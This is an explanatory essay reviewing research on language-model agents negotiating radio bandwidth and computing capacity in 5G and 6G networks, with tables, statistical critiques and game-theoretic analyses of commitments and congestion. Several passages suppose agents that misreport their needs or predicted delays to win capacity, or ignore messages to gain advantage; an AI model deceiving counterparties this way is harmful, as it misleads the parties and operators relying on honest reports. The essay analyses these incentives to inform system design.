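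*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates two network slices that share a radio link and a nearby server. One carries broadband traffic and must keep its delay under 50 milliseconds. The other carries traffic that is more sensitive to delay, and its limit is 10 milliseconds. Each slice has an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agents have up to five rounds to divide 40 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of processing capacity.

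Data in each slice waits first for the server and then for the radio. The server processes data at a rate that depends on the slice's share of processing capacity, then passes it to the radio queue. The radio empties that queue at a rate that depends on the slice's bandwidth and signal quality. The average delay is the average amount of data waiting divided by the rate at which new data arrives. Extra bandwidth doesn't shorten the wait at the server, so an agent has to work out which queue is the bottleneck.

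Because signal quality varies, the same allocation can produce a range of delays. Each agent therefore tests a proposal on a digital twin, which simulates it many times with randomly chosen signal quality. Chergui and colleagues compared agents that looked at the mean delay with agents that looked at conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average delay in the worst cases.

Suppose that under one allocation, 95 of 100 packets take 6 milliseconds and the other 5 take 30. The mean is 7.2 milliseconds, within a 10-millisecond limit, but the CVaR for the worst 5% is 30 milliseconds. An agent that uses only the mean would accept this allocation, while one that uses CVaR would ask for more capacity. The experiment used a much more extreme threshold, the worst 0.001% of cases.

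The language model suggests allocations, and ordinary code tests and adjusts them. A log in the paper shows the steps:

| Step | Broadband slice | Its CVaR | Low-delay slice | Its CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening split | 21.9 MHz, 21.9 GHz | 16.9 ms | 18.1 MHz, 18.1 GHz | 11.2 ms |
| Best of the model's three suggestions | 14 MHz, 14 GHz | 26.4 ms | 23 MHz, 19.5 GHz | 9.3 ms |
| After the fixed search | 14 MHz, 4 GHz | 36.5 ms | No change | 9.3 ms |

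The code treats a slice as having too much capacity if its CVaR is below 60% of its limit. It therefore took processing capacity from the broadband slice, 2 GHz at a time, until the predicted delay rose above 30 milliseconds. None of the model's proposals had gone as low as 4 GHz.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent but did not run the search without a language model, so it is unclear how much the model contributes. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), from the same group, repeats an argument that comparing language-model agents with specialised learned controllers is often a "category error", because the two suit different kinds of work. That argument doesn't apply to testing the search alone, because the search is already part of the system.

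In 20 negotiations, the mean-based agents broke the 10-millisecond limit 5 times and the 50-millisecond limit once. The risk-aware agents never broke either limit, but they used more capacity and so saved less energy. Their median saving was about 17%, compared with about 27% for the mean-based agents.

With so few negotiations, the difference could be luck. If both kinds of agent were equally likely to break the strict limit, all 5 failures would come from the same kind one time in 16. The mean-based agents were also a weak comparison because they left no safety margin, whereas any operator that has promised to limit delay would leave one. A tougher comparison would include agents that used the mean but aimed for 8 milliseconds instead of 10.

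### Whether the tests reached rare events

The worst 0.001% of cases is one case in 100,000. Chergui and colleagues do not state how many samples the twin draws. With 10,000 samples, the worst 0.001% would contain a tenth of a sample on average, so the "average of the worst cases" would be the single worst result. Averaging even 100 such cases would take about 10 million samples.

A small sample may do little harm in this simulation, however. The amount of data that each unit of bandwidth can carry is uniformly distributed between 5 and 7. The delay is longest at 5, and 1,000 samples would come very close to that maximum delay. The risk-aware agents were in effect planning for the worst signal the simulation allowed, which largely explains their perfect record.

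Real signals can fall much further. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, replayed signal records from moving vehicles on a 5G testbed, and the cell's capacity dropped from 120 megabits per second (Mbps) to 30 where coverage was poor. An agent that had planned for a range of 5 to 7 would not have anticipated such a large drop.

The number of trials is also too small to support a claim about one case in 100,000. With no failures in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

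The agents also use a confidence score as a safeguard, based on how widely the simulated delays vary. Each agent multiplies its delay limit by this score, so a score of 0.8 lowers a 10-millisecond limit to 8 milliseconds. But the score does not measure whether the simulation is right, and a twin that underestimates traffic could still produce a high score. The agents may not have applied the rule consistently. In one printed log, a proposal with a CVaR of 9.82 milliseconds and a score of 0.94 passes against the full 10-millisecond limit, although the rule would have lowered the limit to 9.4.

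*Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the sampling with a formula. If delays follow an exponential distribution, the average of the worst fraction α of cases is the mean multiplied by 1 − ln α. For the worst 0.001%, this is about 12.5 times the mean. An agent using the formula therefore still checks the mean, but against a limit of 0.8 milliseconds instead of 10. This avoids the sampling problem, but the result depends entirely on the assumed distribution, and the simulated low-delay traffic includes regular bursts that don't fit it. The researchers ran 200 trials and checked ten time steps after each deal, for a total of 2,000 steps per strategy, which is still too few to observe an event that happens once in 100,000.

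The follow-up is mainly about the agents' opening requests. The agents tended to stay close to these requests and reserved more capacity than they needed. When the researchers drew the opening requests at random, usually slightly below the estimated need, energy savings reached 25%. A small model running locally answered in 0.95 seconds on average.

Opening low makes sense for the two slice agents because they have nearly the same goals. Both try to save energy, and both treat spare capacity as a fault to correct. They also report their predicted delays to each other honestly, behaving like parts of one company despite their separate roles. An agent for firm A would not give back 20 units because its delay was comfortably low, unless someone paid it to. It would also have reason to open high, as the most successful model did in the Yale bargaining tournament.

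### Agoran's brokers and trust score

In *Agoran*, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built a system that works more like a market. Each customer has a broker agent, and the operator has a mediator agent. An optimiser searches for allocations in which no measure, such as throughput or cost, can be improved without worsening another. It gives the agents three of these allocations, and they must agree on one. Because the language models choose only between allocations the optimiser has found feasible, they cannot agree to one the network is unable to deliver.

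The researchers trained small Llama models on 100 negotiations written by GPT-4.1, then compared these models with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o and three people separately rated the conversations out of 5.

| Model | Time to settle | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 s | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.83 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.24 s | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.94 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 3.05 s | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.48 |
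| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1.30 s | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.05 |

The paper's claim that the smallest model achieves about 78% of GPT-4.1's quality relies on GPT-4o's ratings. The figure is 65% with human ratings, but the human raters also scored the 8-billion-parameter model almost level with GPT-4.1. Both sets of ratings cover coherence, fairness, alignment with the task and harmlessness. Neither measures how good a deal the agent got for its customer, so a polite agent that conceded everything could score well.

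The trust score is a separate calculation with fixed rules. Coherence accounts for 85% of it and depends mostly on whether the figures an agent cites are correct. The other 15% is a "satisfaction" score, which depends on whether the agent's choice is valid, suits its stated goal and matches the mediator's recommendation. The smallest model had a perfect satisfaction score but the lowest trust score, because it got many figures wrong. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues conclude that small models like this are unsuitable for high-stakes negotiations.

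Rewarding agreement with the mediator is harder to defend when the mediator works for the seller. An agent that disagrees loses 5% of its maximum trust score, even if its customer has a good reason to want a different offer. The penalty is small, but whoever runs the system can change the weights. Another model checks messages for toxicity or manipulation and can issue warnings or fines that temporarily reduce an agent's influence. In tests, the threat of a warning moved toxic agents about 20% closer to the group's position. The researchers gave these agents toxic or disagreeable personalities, which made them easier to detect than a polite agent that overstates its needs.

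Such an agent could do well in Agoran. The optimiser builds its offers around each customer's stated minimums, so a customer that needs 60 Mbps has a reason to claim it needs 70. Customers also send their budget limits to the operator's mediator, which exposes those limits just as a readable intent wallet does.

The full system ran on a single 5G cell with three imaginary customers: an airport lounge streaming video, a factory controlling robots and a network of city sensors. In the first phase, the agents had these offers to choose from:

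| Result | Offer 1 | Offer 2 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport's throughput | 60.7 Mbps | 60.0 Mbps | 60.1 Mbps |
| Factory's delay | 1.49 ms | 1.48 ms | 1.48 ms |
| Sensors' cost | €2.19 | €2.19 | €1.64 |
| Total power | 26.2 W | 22.8 W | 28.2 W |

All the agents accepted offer 2 after one exchange of messages. The customers had very little to disagree about, since the offers differ mainly in power, which the operator had told its mediator to keep low. The paper nevertheless presents the result as consensus despite conflicting priorities.

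Agoran also did much better than a fixed allocation. The airport's median delay fell by 73%, from 5.7 to 1.5 milliseconds, and the factory's throughput rose by 66%, from 35 to 58 Mbps. Over the whole trace, the factory's slice used 8.3% less radio capacity. However, the delay and throughput gains came at night, when the customers swapped needs. The airport turned to gaming, which needs a short delay, and the factory began uploading large files, but the fixed allocation kept its daytime settings. An operator could have achieved much of the same gain without negotiation by changing the settings on a timetable.

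### A mediator with its own target

In *Symbiotic Agents*, several tenants (companies that share one operator's network) negotiate a single throughput level for all of them, between 0 and 100 Mbps, so a tenant that gets the level it wants doesn't take capacity from another. The operator's mediator proposes a compromise in each round. Before the negotiation, an optimiser uses the tenants' requests to calculate a range that should contain the best compromise. It adds this range to every agent's instructions, and an agent must justify any proposal outside it.

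Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein measured how far the agents ended up from the best compromise:

| Negotiators | Average error | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the optimiser | 0.6 Mbps | 10 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the optimiser | 0.7 Mbps | 23.4 s |
| Tuned optimiser alone | 0.9 Mbps | Almost none |
| GPT-4o alone | 9.0 Mbps | 10 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 13.3 Mbps | 35.1 s |
| Untuned optimiser alone | 22.0 Mbps | Almost none |

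The optimiser gives the agents an approximate answer, so their success in finding the right one is unsurprising. The tuned optimiser alone is only 0.3 Mbps less accurate than GPT-4o with the optimiser, and it doesn't need ten seconds of conversation. The language model adds almost nothing to accuracy, though it can still read a request in plain words and explain the outcome.

The tenants' instructions describe the mediator as "a trusted entity", but it belongs to the operator. The optimiser's formula also pulls the result towards a throughput level the operator prefers. In one log, the tenants want 50 and 100 Mbps, which average 75, but the mediator receives a range of 62 to 70. The operator's preference may explain the difference. A tenant that had to pay for the service would want to know the operator's preferred level before trusting the range.

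Tenants can also manipulate the range, because it depends on what they claim to want. Leaving aside the operator's preference, the formula averages the requests. If one tenant wants 40 Mbps and another wants 60, the result is 50. But if the second tenant claims to want 80, the result is 60, the amount it actually wanted. The optimiser then puts a range around 60 into the honest tenant's instructions as the best compromise, so a mechanism meant to restrain greedy agents helps the dishonest one. The experiments varied the tenants' requests widely but did not examine whether a tenant could gain by misreporting them.

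In a demonstration with three tenants, the system used 44% less radio capacity than one with a fixed target of 55 Mbps, partly because it provided less service. When the signal weakened, the fixed system used all its capacity to deliver at most about 30 Mbps, while the tenants agreed to accept 13 Mbps. The tenants later agreed to switch the radio network off until the signal improved.

### An auction with one owner's money

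*Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which language models set priorities but do not bargain. An operator describes a situation, such as a fire, in ordinary words, and a model gives each affected slice a priority from 1 to 10. Software then sets the slice's budget, income and bidding strength in proportion to its priority.

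Every 30 seconds, each slice's agent measures how busy the slice is and calculates a bid by a fixed formula. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid out of its artificial budget. The winner takes additional capacity first from whatever is unused and then from the other slices, which always keep a guaranteed minimum. Because the model runs only when the operator gives a new instruction, a slow or inconsistent answer cannot delay an auction.

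The researchers tested this on a real computing cluster with 35 Mbps to share. They ran each of two scenarios 30 times, for 15 minutes each time. In one scenario, three emergency services needed video at overlapping times.

| Slice | Highest priority | Share of the run at raised priority | Average bid | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 9 | 47% | 59.7 | 15.0 Mbps |
| Police | 9 | 31% | 62.0 | 9.9 Mbps |
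| Ambulance | 10 | 33% | 62.3 | 9.8 Mbps |

The firefighters had the lowest average bid but received the most bandwidth. Prediger and colleagues attribute this to timing. The firefighters' priority was raised for the longest time, and mostly while the other services' priorities were not. A new instruction usually changed the bids and bandwidth within one round, but video quality took another one to two minutes to change. When the police began a chase, the ambulance lost about half its bandwidth. An operator that relied on this system for emergencies would need to set the guaranteed minimums carefully.

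In the other scenario, the slices had fixed priorities of 8, 5 and 3, and their traffic stopped and restarted at different times. The slices received 19.7, 9.7 and 5.3 Mbps on average, close to the 17.5, 10.9 and 6.6 Mbps they would get if 35 Mbps were divided in proportion to priority. The auction can also move capacity away from a slice that has stopped sending traffic, but it was slow to return it. The highest-priority slice needed about three minutes to recover, and the lowest-priority slice stayed near its 1 Mbps minimum even after its traffic resumed. Prediger and colleagues did not run a fixed allocation for comparison, so the experiment shows that the auction responds to priorities but not that it works better than a simpler rule.

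Second-price payments normally give bidders a reason to bid honestly, but these agents don't need one because the operator writes their bidding formula and sets their budgets. If the agents had separate owners, a selfish agent would always request as much capacity as it could get, because the winner's price does not depend on the amount requested. It could also send itself useless traffic to look busy and justify a higher bid. The losers receive nothing for the capacity they give up.

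### Agents from different operators

*AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to negotiation between agents with different owners. In its design, agents from different mobile operators negotiate over the connection the operators use to share services, for instance to keep a customer's service running as the customer moves between networks. The agents exchange messages through the A2A protocol and test proposals on digital twins.

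The operators are separate companies, but the design has their agents "cooperatively negotiate" and share measurements and alarms. A real operator might falsely tell a partner that its network was full to save capacity for its own customers. The partner could not easily check this, because the measurements it would need come from the same operator.

A small change to the two-slice simulation would show how much this matters. The researchers could reward the broadband agent for every unit of capacity it keeps and let it misreport its predicted delay. They could then count how often the low-delay slice misses its 10-millisecond limit, even when an agent plans perfectly for the worst cases.

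## What goes wrong when agents cannot see each other's commitments

Agents that bargain well can still get a bad result if they act without knowing what the others have promised. An operator may sell the same capacity twice. Two customers may each insist on more than the path can hold. Many agents may see the same price and all switch to the same path. These failures look alike from outside because demand exceeds capacity in all of them, but their causes differ, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

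### Selling the same capacity twice

Suppose an operator has two sales agents, one serving A and one serving B, and the path has 100 free units.

| Time | Agent serving A | Agent serving B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the inventory: 100 units free | |
| 10:00:01 | | Reads the inventory: 100 units free |
| 10:00:02 | Signs a contract for 60 units | |
| 10:00:03 | | Signs a contract for 60 units |

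Each agent checked the inventory and sold fewer units than it showed, but together they sold 120 units, more than were in stock. A more capable model would have made the same mistake, because other agents can make sales after an agent reads the inventory and before it updates it.

The risk grows with the length of the gap. If other orders for the path arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a gap of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t). That is about 3% for a gap of two seconds and 39% for 30 seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the deal, another order is almost certain to arrive. In the negotiation draft, the gap includes the time A's agent spends considering the quote. Reservations can close the gap, but only if every seller records them in the same place.

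Two resellers that sell capacity on one path can make the same mistake if they keep separate records.

Selling more than 100 units can be reasonable. If A and B each need their full 60 units 10% of the time, and their busy periods are unrelated, both need them at once only 1% of the time. If they are trading firms that respond to the same news, this will happen more often. An operator that oversells on purpose has estimated this risk and can reflect it in the price and the guarantee. One that double-books doesn't know about the risk, so it may guarantee 60 units to both firms and not discover the problem until the busiest hour of the year.

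Once the operator notices, it can still give 60 units to A and 40 to B, the best division in the two-firm example. But B may have turned down another supplier or scheduled a job that needs all 60, so the 40 units may now be worth less to B than the $80 in the example.

### Two firm claims on one path

Even if the operator's records are perfect, customers' claims can conflict. Suppose customers A and B must each submit a final claim for 60 or 40 units of capacity, at $1 a unit, without seeing the other's claim. If both claim 60, the operator rejects both claims and neither customer gets any capacity.

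| | B claims 40 | B claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A claims 40 | A gains $50, B gains $40 | A gains $50, B gains $50 |
| A claims 60 | A gains $70, B gains $40 | Neither gains anything |

Each firm wants to claim 60 if the other claims 40, and 40 if the other claims 60. So there are two stable outcomes, and each firm prefers the one in which it gets the larger block. If both firms expect A to get the larger block, perhaps because A always has, they can reach that outcome without a collision.

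Without such an expectation, each firm has to guess. The game has a third equilibrium for this situation, in which each firm chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two claims. A gains $50 for certain by claiming 40. If B claims 60 with probability q, A expects to gain $70(1 − q) by claiming 60, which equals $50 when q is 2/7. Similarly, B gains $40 for certain by claiming 40. If A claims 60 with probability p, B expects to gain $50(1 − p) by claiming 60, which equals $40 when p is 1/5.

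| Claims | Probability | Surplus | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 40 | 5/35 | $110 | $0 |
| A 40, B 60 | 8/35 | $100 | $2.29 |
| Both 40 | 20/35 | $90 | $11.43 |
| Both 60 | 2/35 | $0 | $6.29 |

The average surplus is $90, which is $20 below the best possible. The firms collide in 2/35 of cases, or about 6%, but collisions cause less than a third of the loss, so an operator that counted only collisions would miss most of it. More than half of the loss comes from caution, because 57% of the time each firm claims 40 units, leaving 20 unused.

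The firm that values the larger block more claims it less often. Getting 60 units instead of 40 is worth another $20 to A but only $10 to B, so B has to claim 60 more often to keep A indifferent between the two claims.

Whether agents collide depends on how the operator allocates the resource. In one of the games in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), language-model agents bid money for a finely divisible resource. The price per unit is the total of the bids divided by the capacity. If A bids $60 and B bids $40 for 100 units, the price is $1 and they receive 60 and 40 units. If B raises its bid to $60, the price rises to $1.20 and each receives 50. The shares always add up to the capacity, so the agents don't collide. But they can still bid up the price, and Yao and colleagues note that they need some form of coordination to reach the best overall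 outcome.

### The race to commit first

The firms avoid the collision if one can see the other's claim before making its own. If B sees that A has irrevocably claimed 60 units, B does best by claiming 40, and the surplus is $110. If B moves first, it claims 60 units, A claims 40, and the surplus is $100. Both are higher than the $90 average surplus when neither firm can see the other's claim.

But each firm wants to move first, which is worth $20 an hour to A and $10 to B, so both have a reason to commit earlier and earlier, even before they know what they need. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will need only 40 units, which would make the other 20 worthless to it. If A claims 60 units now, it gains $70 if it needs them all and $30 if it doesn't, an average of $58. If it waits for a better forecast, B claims 60 first and A gains $50. A therefore commits early. If it then needs only 40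 units, the total surplus is $70, although it would have been $100 if B had received the larger block.

Both sides can also commit before either learns of the other's commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined two people who bargain by letter. A firm offer binds its writer on signing, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross in the mail, both people are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

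Faster messages don't necessarily solve this problem, because software also commits faster. If two agents react to the same event within 10 milliseconds and a message between them takes 20 milliseconds, each will always commit before the other's message arrives.

Schelling also noticed that a bargainer known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other side's commitment can't deter someone who won't hear of it in time. An agent that ignores incoming messages could therefore win the larger block from one that reads them. This gives every agent a reason to be hard to reach, which makes collisions more likely.

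### When both sides dig in

Vincent Crawford asked in 1982 whether rational bargainers would risk ending up with no deal by committing to incompatible demands. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes Crawford's model. Two bargainers state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns what it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, there is no deal.

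Dutta solves a simple version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole surplus. Each side independently faces the high cost with probability q. In one equilibrium, each side demands (1 + q)/2 of the surplus.

Suppose A and the operator are bargaining over the $70 surplus from 60 units, and q is 20%. Each demands 60% of the surplus, or $42, so A offers $88 and the operator asks for $102.

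| What happens | Probability | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both can back down | 64% | $95 |
| Only the operator can | 16% | $88 |
| Only A can | 16% | $102 |
| Neither can | 4% | No deal |

Each side gains $33.60 on average, compared with $35 if they had agreed on $95. Neither wants to make a smaller demand alone, because it would give up the chance to be locked into its demand while the other side can still change its own.

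Crawford found, surprisingly, that weak commitments can make failure harder to avoid. In the simple version, if q is between zero and a half, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure. When q is high, an aggressive bargainer will probably face an opponent who can't back down. This discourages aggressive demands and makes a safe agreement possible, though not certain. An agent whose principal can only occasionally raise its limit in time falls somewhere in between, as does an operator's agent that sometimes gets permission for a discount before its quote expires.

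Dutta finds that disagreement disappears when both sides face the same cost of backing down, that cost can take any value over a wide range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding. A greedier demand is then less likely to succeed, because it makes giving in harder for the opponent.

Commitments may also expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that commit to incompatible offers and then wait until one commitment lapses. In this model, the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms are. An intent wallet has a time window, so A's agent and an operator with a fixed quote could get stuck waiting like this. If A needs the capacity tonight and the wallet expires on Friday, it would expire too late for A to get the capacity in time.

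People handle simultaneous commitments better than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division. If the other rejected it, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. In theory, responders who could commit to a minimum in advance would demand €10, but they demanded about half the total. When both people could commit at the same time, their demands were even closer to half, and in later rounds they almost always reached a deal. Without advance commitments, failures to agree remained common.

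Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. Software agents may not have these motives. An even split is also easy to identify when both sides can see the €12, but A and the operator hide from each other the figures needed to calculate one.

### When a low ceiling helps

A commitment can also get a better price for the side that makes it. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but sends an agent with authority to pay no more than $16,000. The board that set the limit can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this and hasn't made a commitment of its own, it has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

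A could try the same tactic. It values 60 units at $130, they cost the operator $60, and without commitments the price would be about $95. Suppose A's agent has a mandate to pay at most $70, which the operator can verify and nobody can change in time. The operator can then make at most $10 by selling and nothing by refusing, so it sells for $70 or less. A gains at least $60 instead of $35.

Whether to hide the ceiling from the operator, as advised earlier, depends on how high the ceiling is. An operator that sees a $100 ceiling knows it can charge more than $95, but one that sees a $70 ceiling that can't be changed knows it can't charge more than $70.

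The tactic works only under some strict conditions:

- **The operator has no better customer.** If B offers $90 for the same 60 units, the operator will sell to B.
- **The mandate limits quantity as well as price.** Otherwise, the operator can offer 40 units for $70. It would earn $30 instead of $10, and A's agent would still gain $20 by accepting.
- **Nobody can raise the ceiling.** Schelling warned that if a third party holds the buyer to a limit, the seller can ask that third party to release the buyer. An operator could similarly ask A's agent to check with its principal. If A can issue a new wallet in seconds, the old ceiling isn't much of a commitment.
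- **There is no second wallet.** A valid wallet proves that the agent may spend $70, but not that it lacks another wallet with a higher limit. The range proof described earlier has the same weakness, because it proves that A can afford a quote without proving that A can't afford a higher one.

Reputation can sometimes replace a formal limit, and it probably favours the operator. Schelling argued that the advantage goes to the side that can point to other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it. An operator with a thousand customers can credibly refuse to give A a discount because the others would demand one too. A has only one contract at stake, so it can't make the same argument. The operator's argument is weaker if its prices are secret, because other customers won't learn about the discount.

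### When the operator cannot check the ceiling

A ceiling that the operator cannot verify may do nothing except lose A the deal. Every customer has a reason to claim a low limit, so the operator may not believe A's agent. Suppose the operator must choose between accepting $70 and making a final demand for $95. Accepting earns it $10, while insisting earns it $35 if A is bluffing and nothing if the ceiling is real. It therefore accepts $70 only if it thinks the chance that the ceiling is real is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

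If the operator insists and A was bluffing, A pays $95 and has lost nothing by trying. If the ceiling was real, A loses the $35 it would have gained with a more flexible agent. The loss may be smaller if the operator can make a lower offer after a refusal, since A might then still get the capacity, only later.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues more generally that an agent's hidden contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. In A's case, if the operator insists on $95, A would be better off having secretly allowed its agent to pay $95. The operator knows this, so it has no reason to believe that A set a lower limit.

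Hidden contracts can matter when Katz's conditions fail. For example, a human agent may care about risk or effort in ways that its contract can't fully correct. A program that follows its instructions exactly has no such preferences, so it is probably close to the case where hidden instructions are useless as a commitment. Past behaviour could still make a limit believable. An operator that has seen A's agent refuse $95 twenty times has good evidence of a limit, even without seeing the mandate.

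Hidden instructions can even make a bargainer look weak. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports experiments in which one side made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other accepted or refused. Responders who used a delegate with hidden instructions received less, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a tougher offer. When the delegate's incentives were visible, delegation helped whichever side used it. An operator might similarly assume that a customer's agent will accept whatever it is quoted, so A could do worse by using an agent than by negotiating itself if the operator can't see how firm the agent is.

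### When the other side's view is slightly wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a small error in observing a first move can destroy its advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a game to test this. A leader decides whether to commit, and a follower then decides whether to yield or resist. These are their payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first:

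| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader doesn't commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does better by yielding to a committed leader and resisting an uncommitted one. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits and earns 4.80 marks instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the report the follower receives of that choice is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has committed will yield even if the report shows otherwise, because it will treat that report as an error. The leader can then earn 6.40 marks by not committing, so it can't be an equilibrium for the leader to always commit. If neither player chooses at random, the only equilibrium left is for the leader not to commit and the follower to resist.

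Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell had left out random choices. If the leader commits nearly always, but not every time, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report. They showed that such an equilibrium always exists and that its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the report is rarely wrong.

The experiment by Huck and Müller supports their view. When reports were 99% accurate, 19 of 20 leaders committed in the fifth and final round. When reports were 90% accurate, the number of leaders who committed rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. In a separate group of 11 leaders who played ten rounds, it rose from 3 to 9. Most followers believed the report, and leaders learned to rely on that. An occasional error in a record of commitments is therefore unlikely to make the record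 useless, though inexperienced agents may take time to trust it.

A small cost of checking causes a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and the leader then has no reason to commit. An operator can avoid this problem by checking every wallet automatically, because it then doesn't decide each time whether checking is worth the effort.

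Errors do less damage in the claim game. A can get the larger block even if neither agent sees the other's claim, but when reports can be wrong, moving first no longer guarantees it. If B is convinced that A has claimed 40 units, B can dismiss a report of 60 as a mistake and claim 60 itself. If A expects this, A will claim 40.

### Many agents reacting alike

When many agents share a network, even small claims on its resources can together cause trouble. In Saunders's *Q&A*, Joe Cumello, who runs the network-automation company Blue Planet, warns of thousands of agents making reasonable decisions with competing objectives. He offers no data, but a much older example shows how reasonable decisions can have a bad combined result.

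The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 using two roads. In a modern version, traffic can take either of two network paths. One always has a delay of 1, and the other has a delay equal to the fraction of all traffic that uses it. The second path is never slower than the first, so every selfish agent takes it, and everyone has a delay of 1.

If a fraction x of the traffic has a delay of x and the rest has a delay of 1, the average delay is x² + (1 − x). The average is lowest, at 0.75, when x is 1/2. Half the traffic then has a delay of 0.5 and the other half a delay of 1. No agent would volunteer for the slower path, because its own delay would rise from 0.5 to 1.

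Better information doesn't help here, because every agent can know exactly what the others are doing and still choose the second path. A charge can help if it reflects the delay each agent imposes on others. If agents would pay $1 to avoid a delay of 1, a charge of 50 cents on the second path makes the two paths equally attractive when each carries half the traffic. The agents on the second path then face 50 cents' worth of delay and a 50-cent charge, so they are no better off than before, and the operator keeps the whole benefit unless it returns the money.

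A different problem arises when agents respond to old information. Suppose ten agents share two identical paths, and each path's delay in milliseconds equals the number of agents using it. Every agent chooses the path that was faster in the last round.

| Round | Agents on path 1 | Agents on path 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 ms on path 1, 4 ms on path 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 ms for everyone |
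| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 ms for everyone |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 ms for everyone |

With five agents on each path, every agent would have a delay of 5 milliseconds. Instead, each has a delay of 10 milliseconds, and they keep switching paths. Each agent's choice would make sense if the other nine stayed where they were.

Current information does help here. If the agents move one at a time and see each move, one leaves path 1 after the first round and the rest stay. Random choice also works, and it requires no communication. If all ten agents are on path 1 and each moves with probability one half, the next round will have between three and seven agents on each path about nine times in ten. If all ten agents use the same cooling-down period, the swings become less frequent but don't stop.

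### Experiments with agents that share scarce capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language-model agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a shared resource. The agents knew the capacity, the number of agents and the recent demand, but they couldn't communicate.

When four agents shared two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds, the chance of three or four heads in four tosses. The comparison between large and small models is uncertain because the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs.

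The coin flip is a good safety benchmark, but the scoring rule encouraged agents to request more often than that. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was no overload, or for staying out when there was one, and lost a point otherwise. If the other three agents flip coins, requesting scores a point with probability 1/2 and staying out with probability only 1/8. In the equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and they overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to the rate expected from selfish play, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

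The agents' instructions strongly affected how often they overloaded the system. With three agents and one unit, agents described as optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and contrarians in 70%. Cautious agents did so in 25%, about the same as agents that request at random one time in three. But a system with little overload can still fail in another way. Across all the experiments, the longest stretch without capacity averaged 73.5 rounds for the agents that requested least often. These agents resemble the two firms that both claim 40 units and leave 20 unused.

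Mori and Johnson suspect that capable models reason alike and therefore make the same choices. Their results with a single personality don't require this explanation, because the agents' choices were only weakly correlated. Three agents that each independently request capacity 80% of the time would cause an overload in about 90% of rounds, which is close to the rate for the optimists. Mori and Johnson's agents may simply have requested capacity too often. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this pattern "competitive resource overreach", in which individually reasonable requests add up to more than the system can supply, even though a workable division exists.

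A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), suggests that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven small language models competed for one to six units of a resource. With less than about one unit for every two agents, simple agents that chose independently caused the fewest overloads. With more capacity, a varied group of agents that learned from experience did best and almost eliminated overloads.

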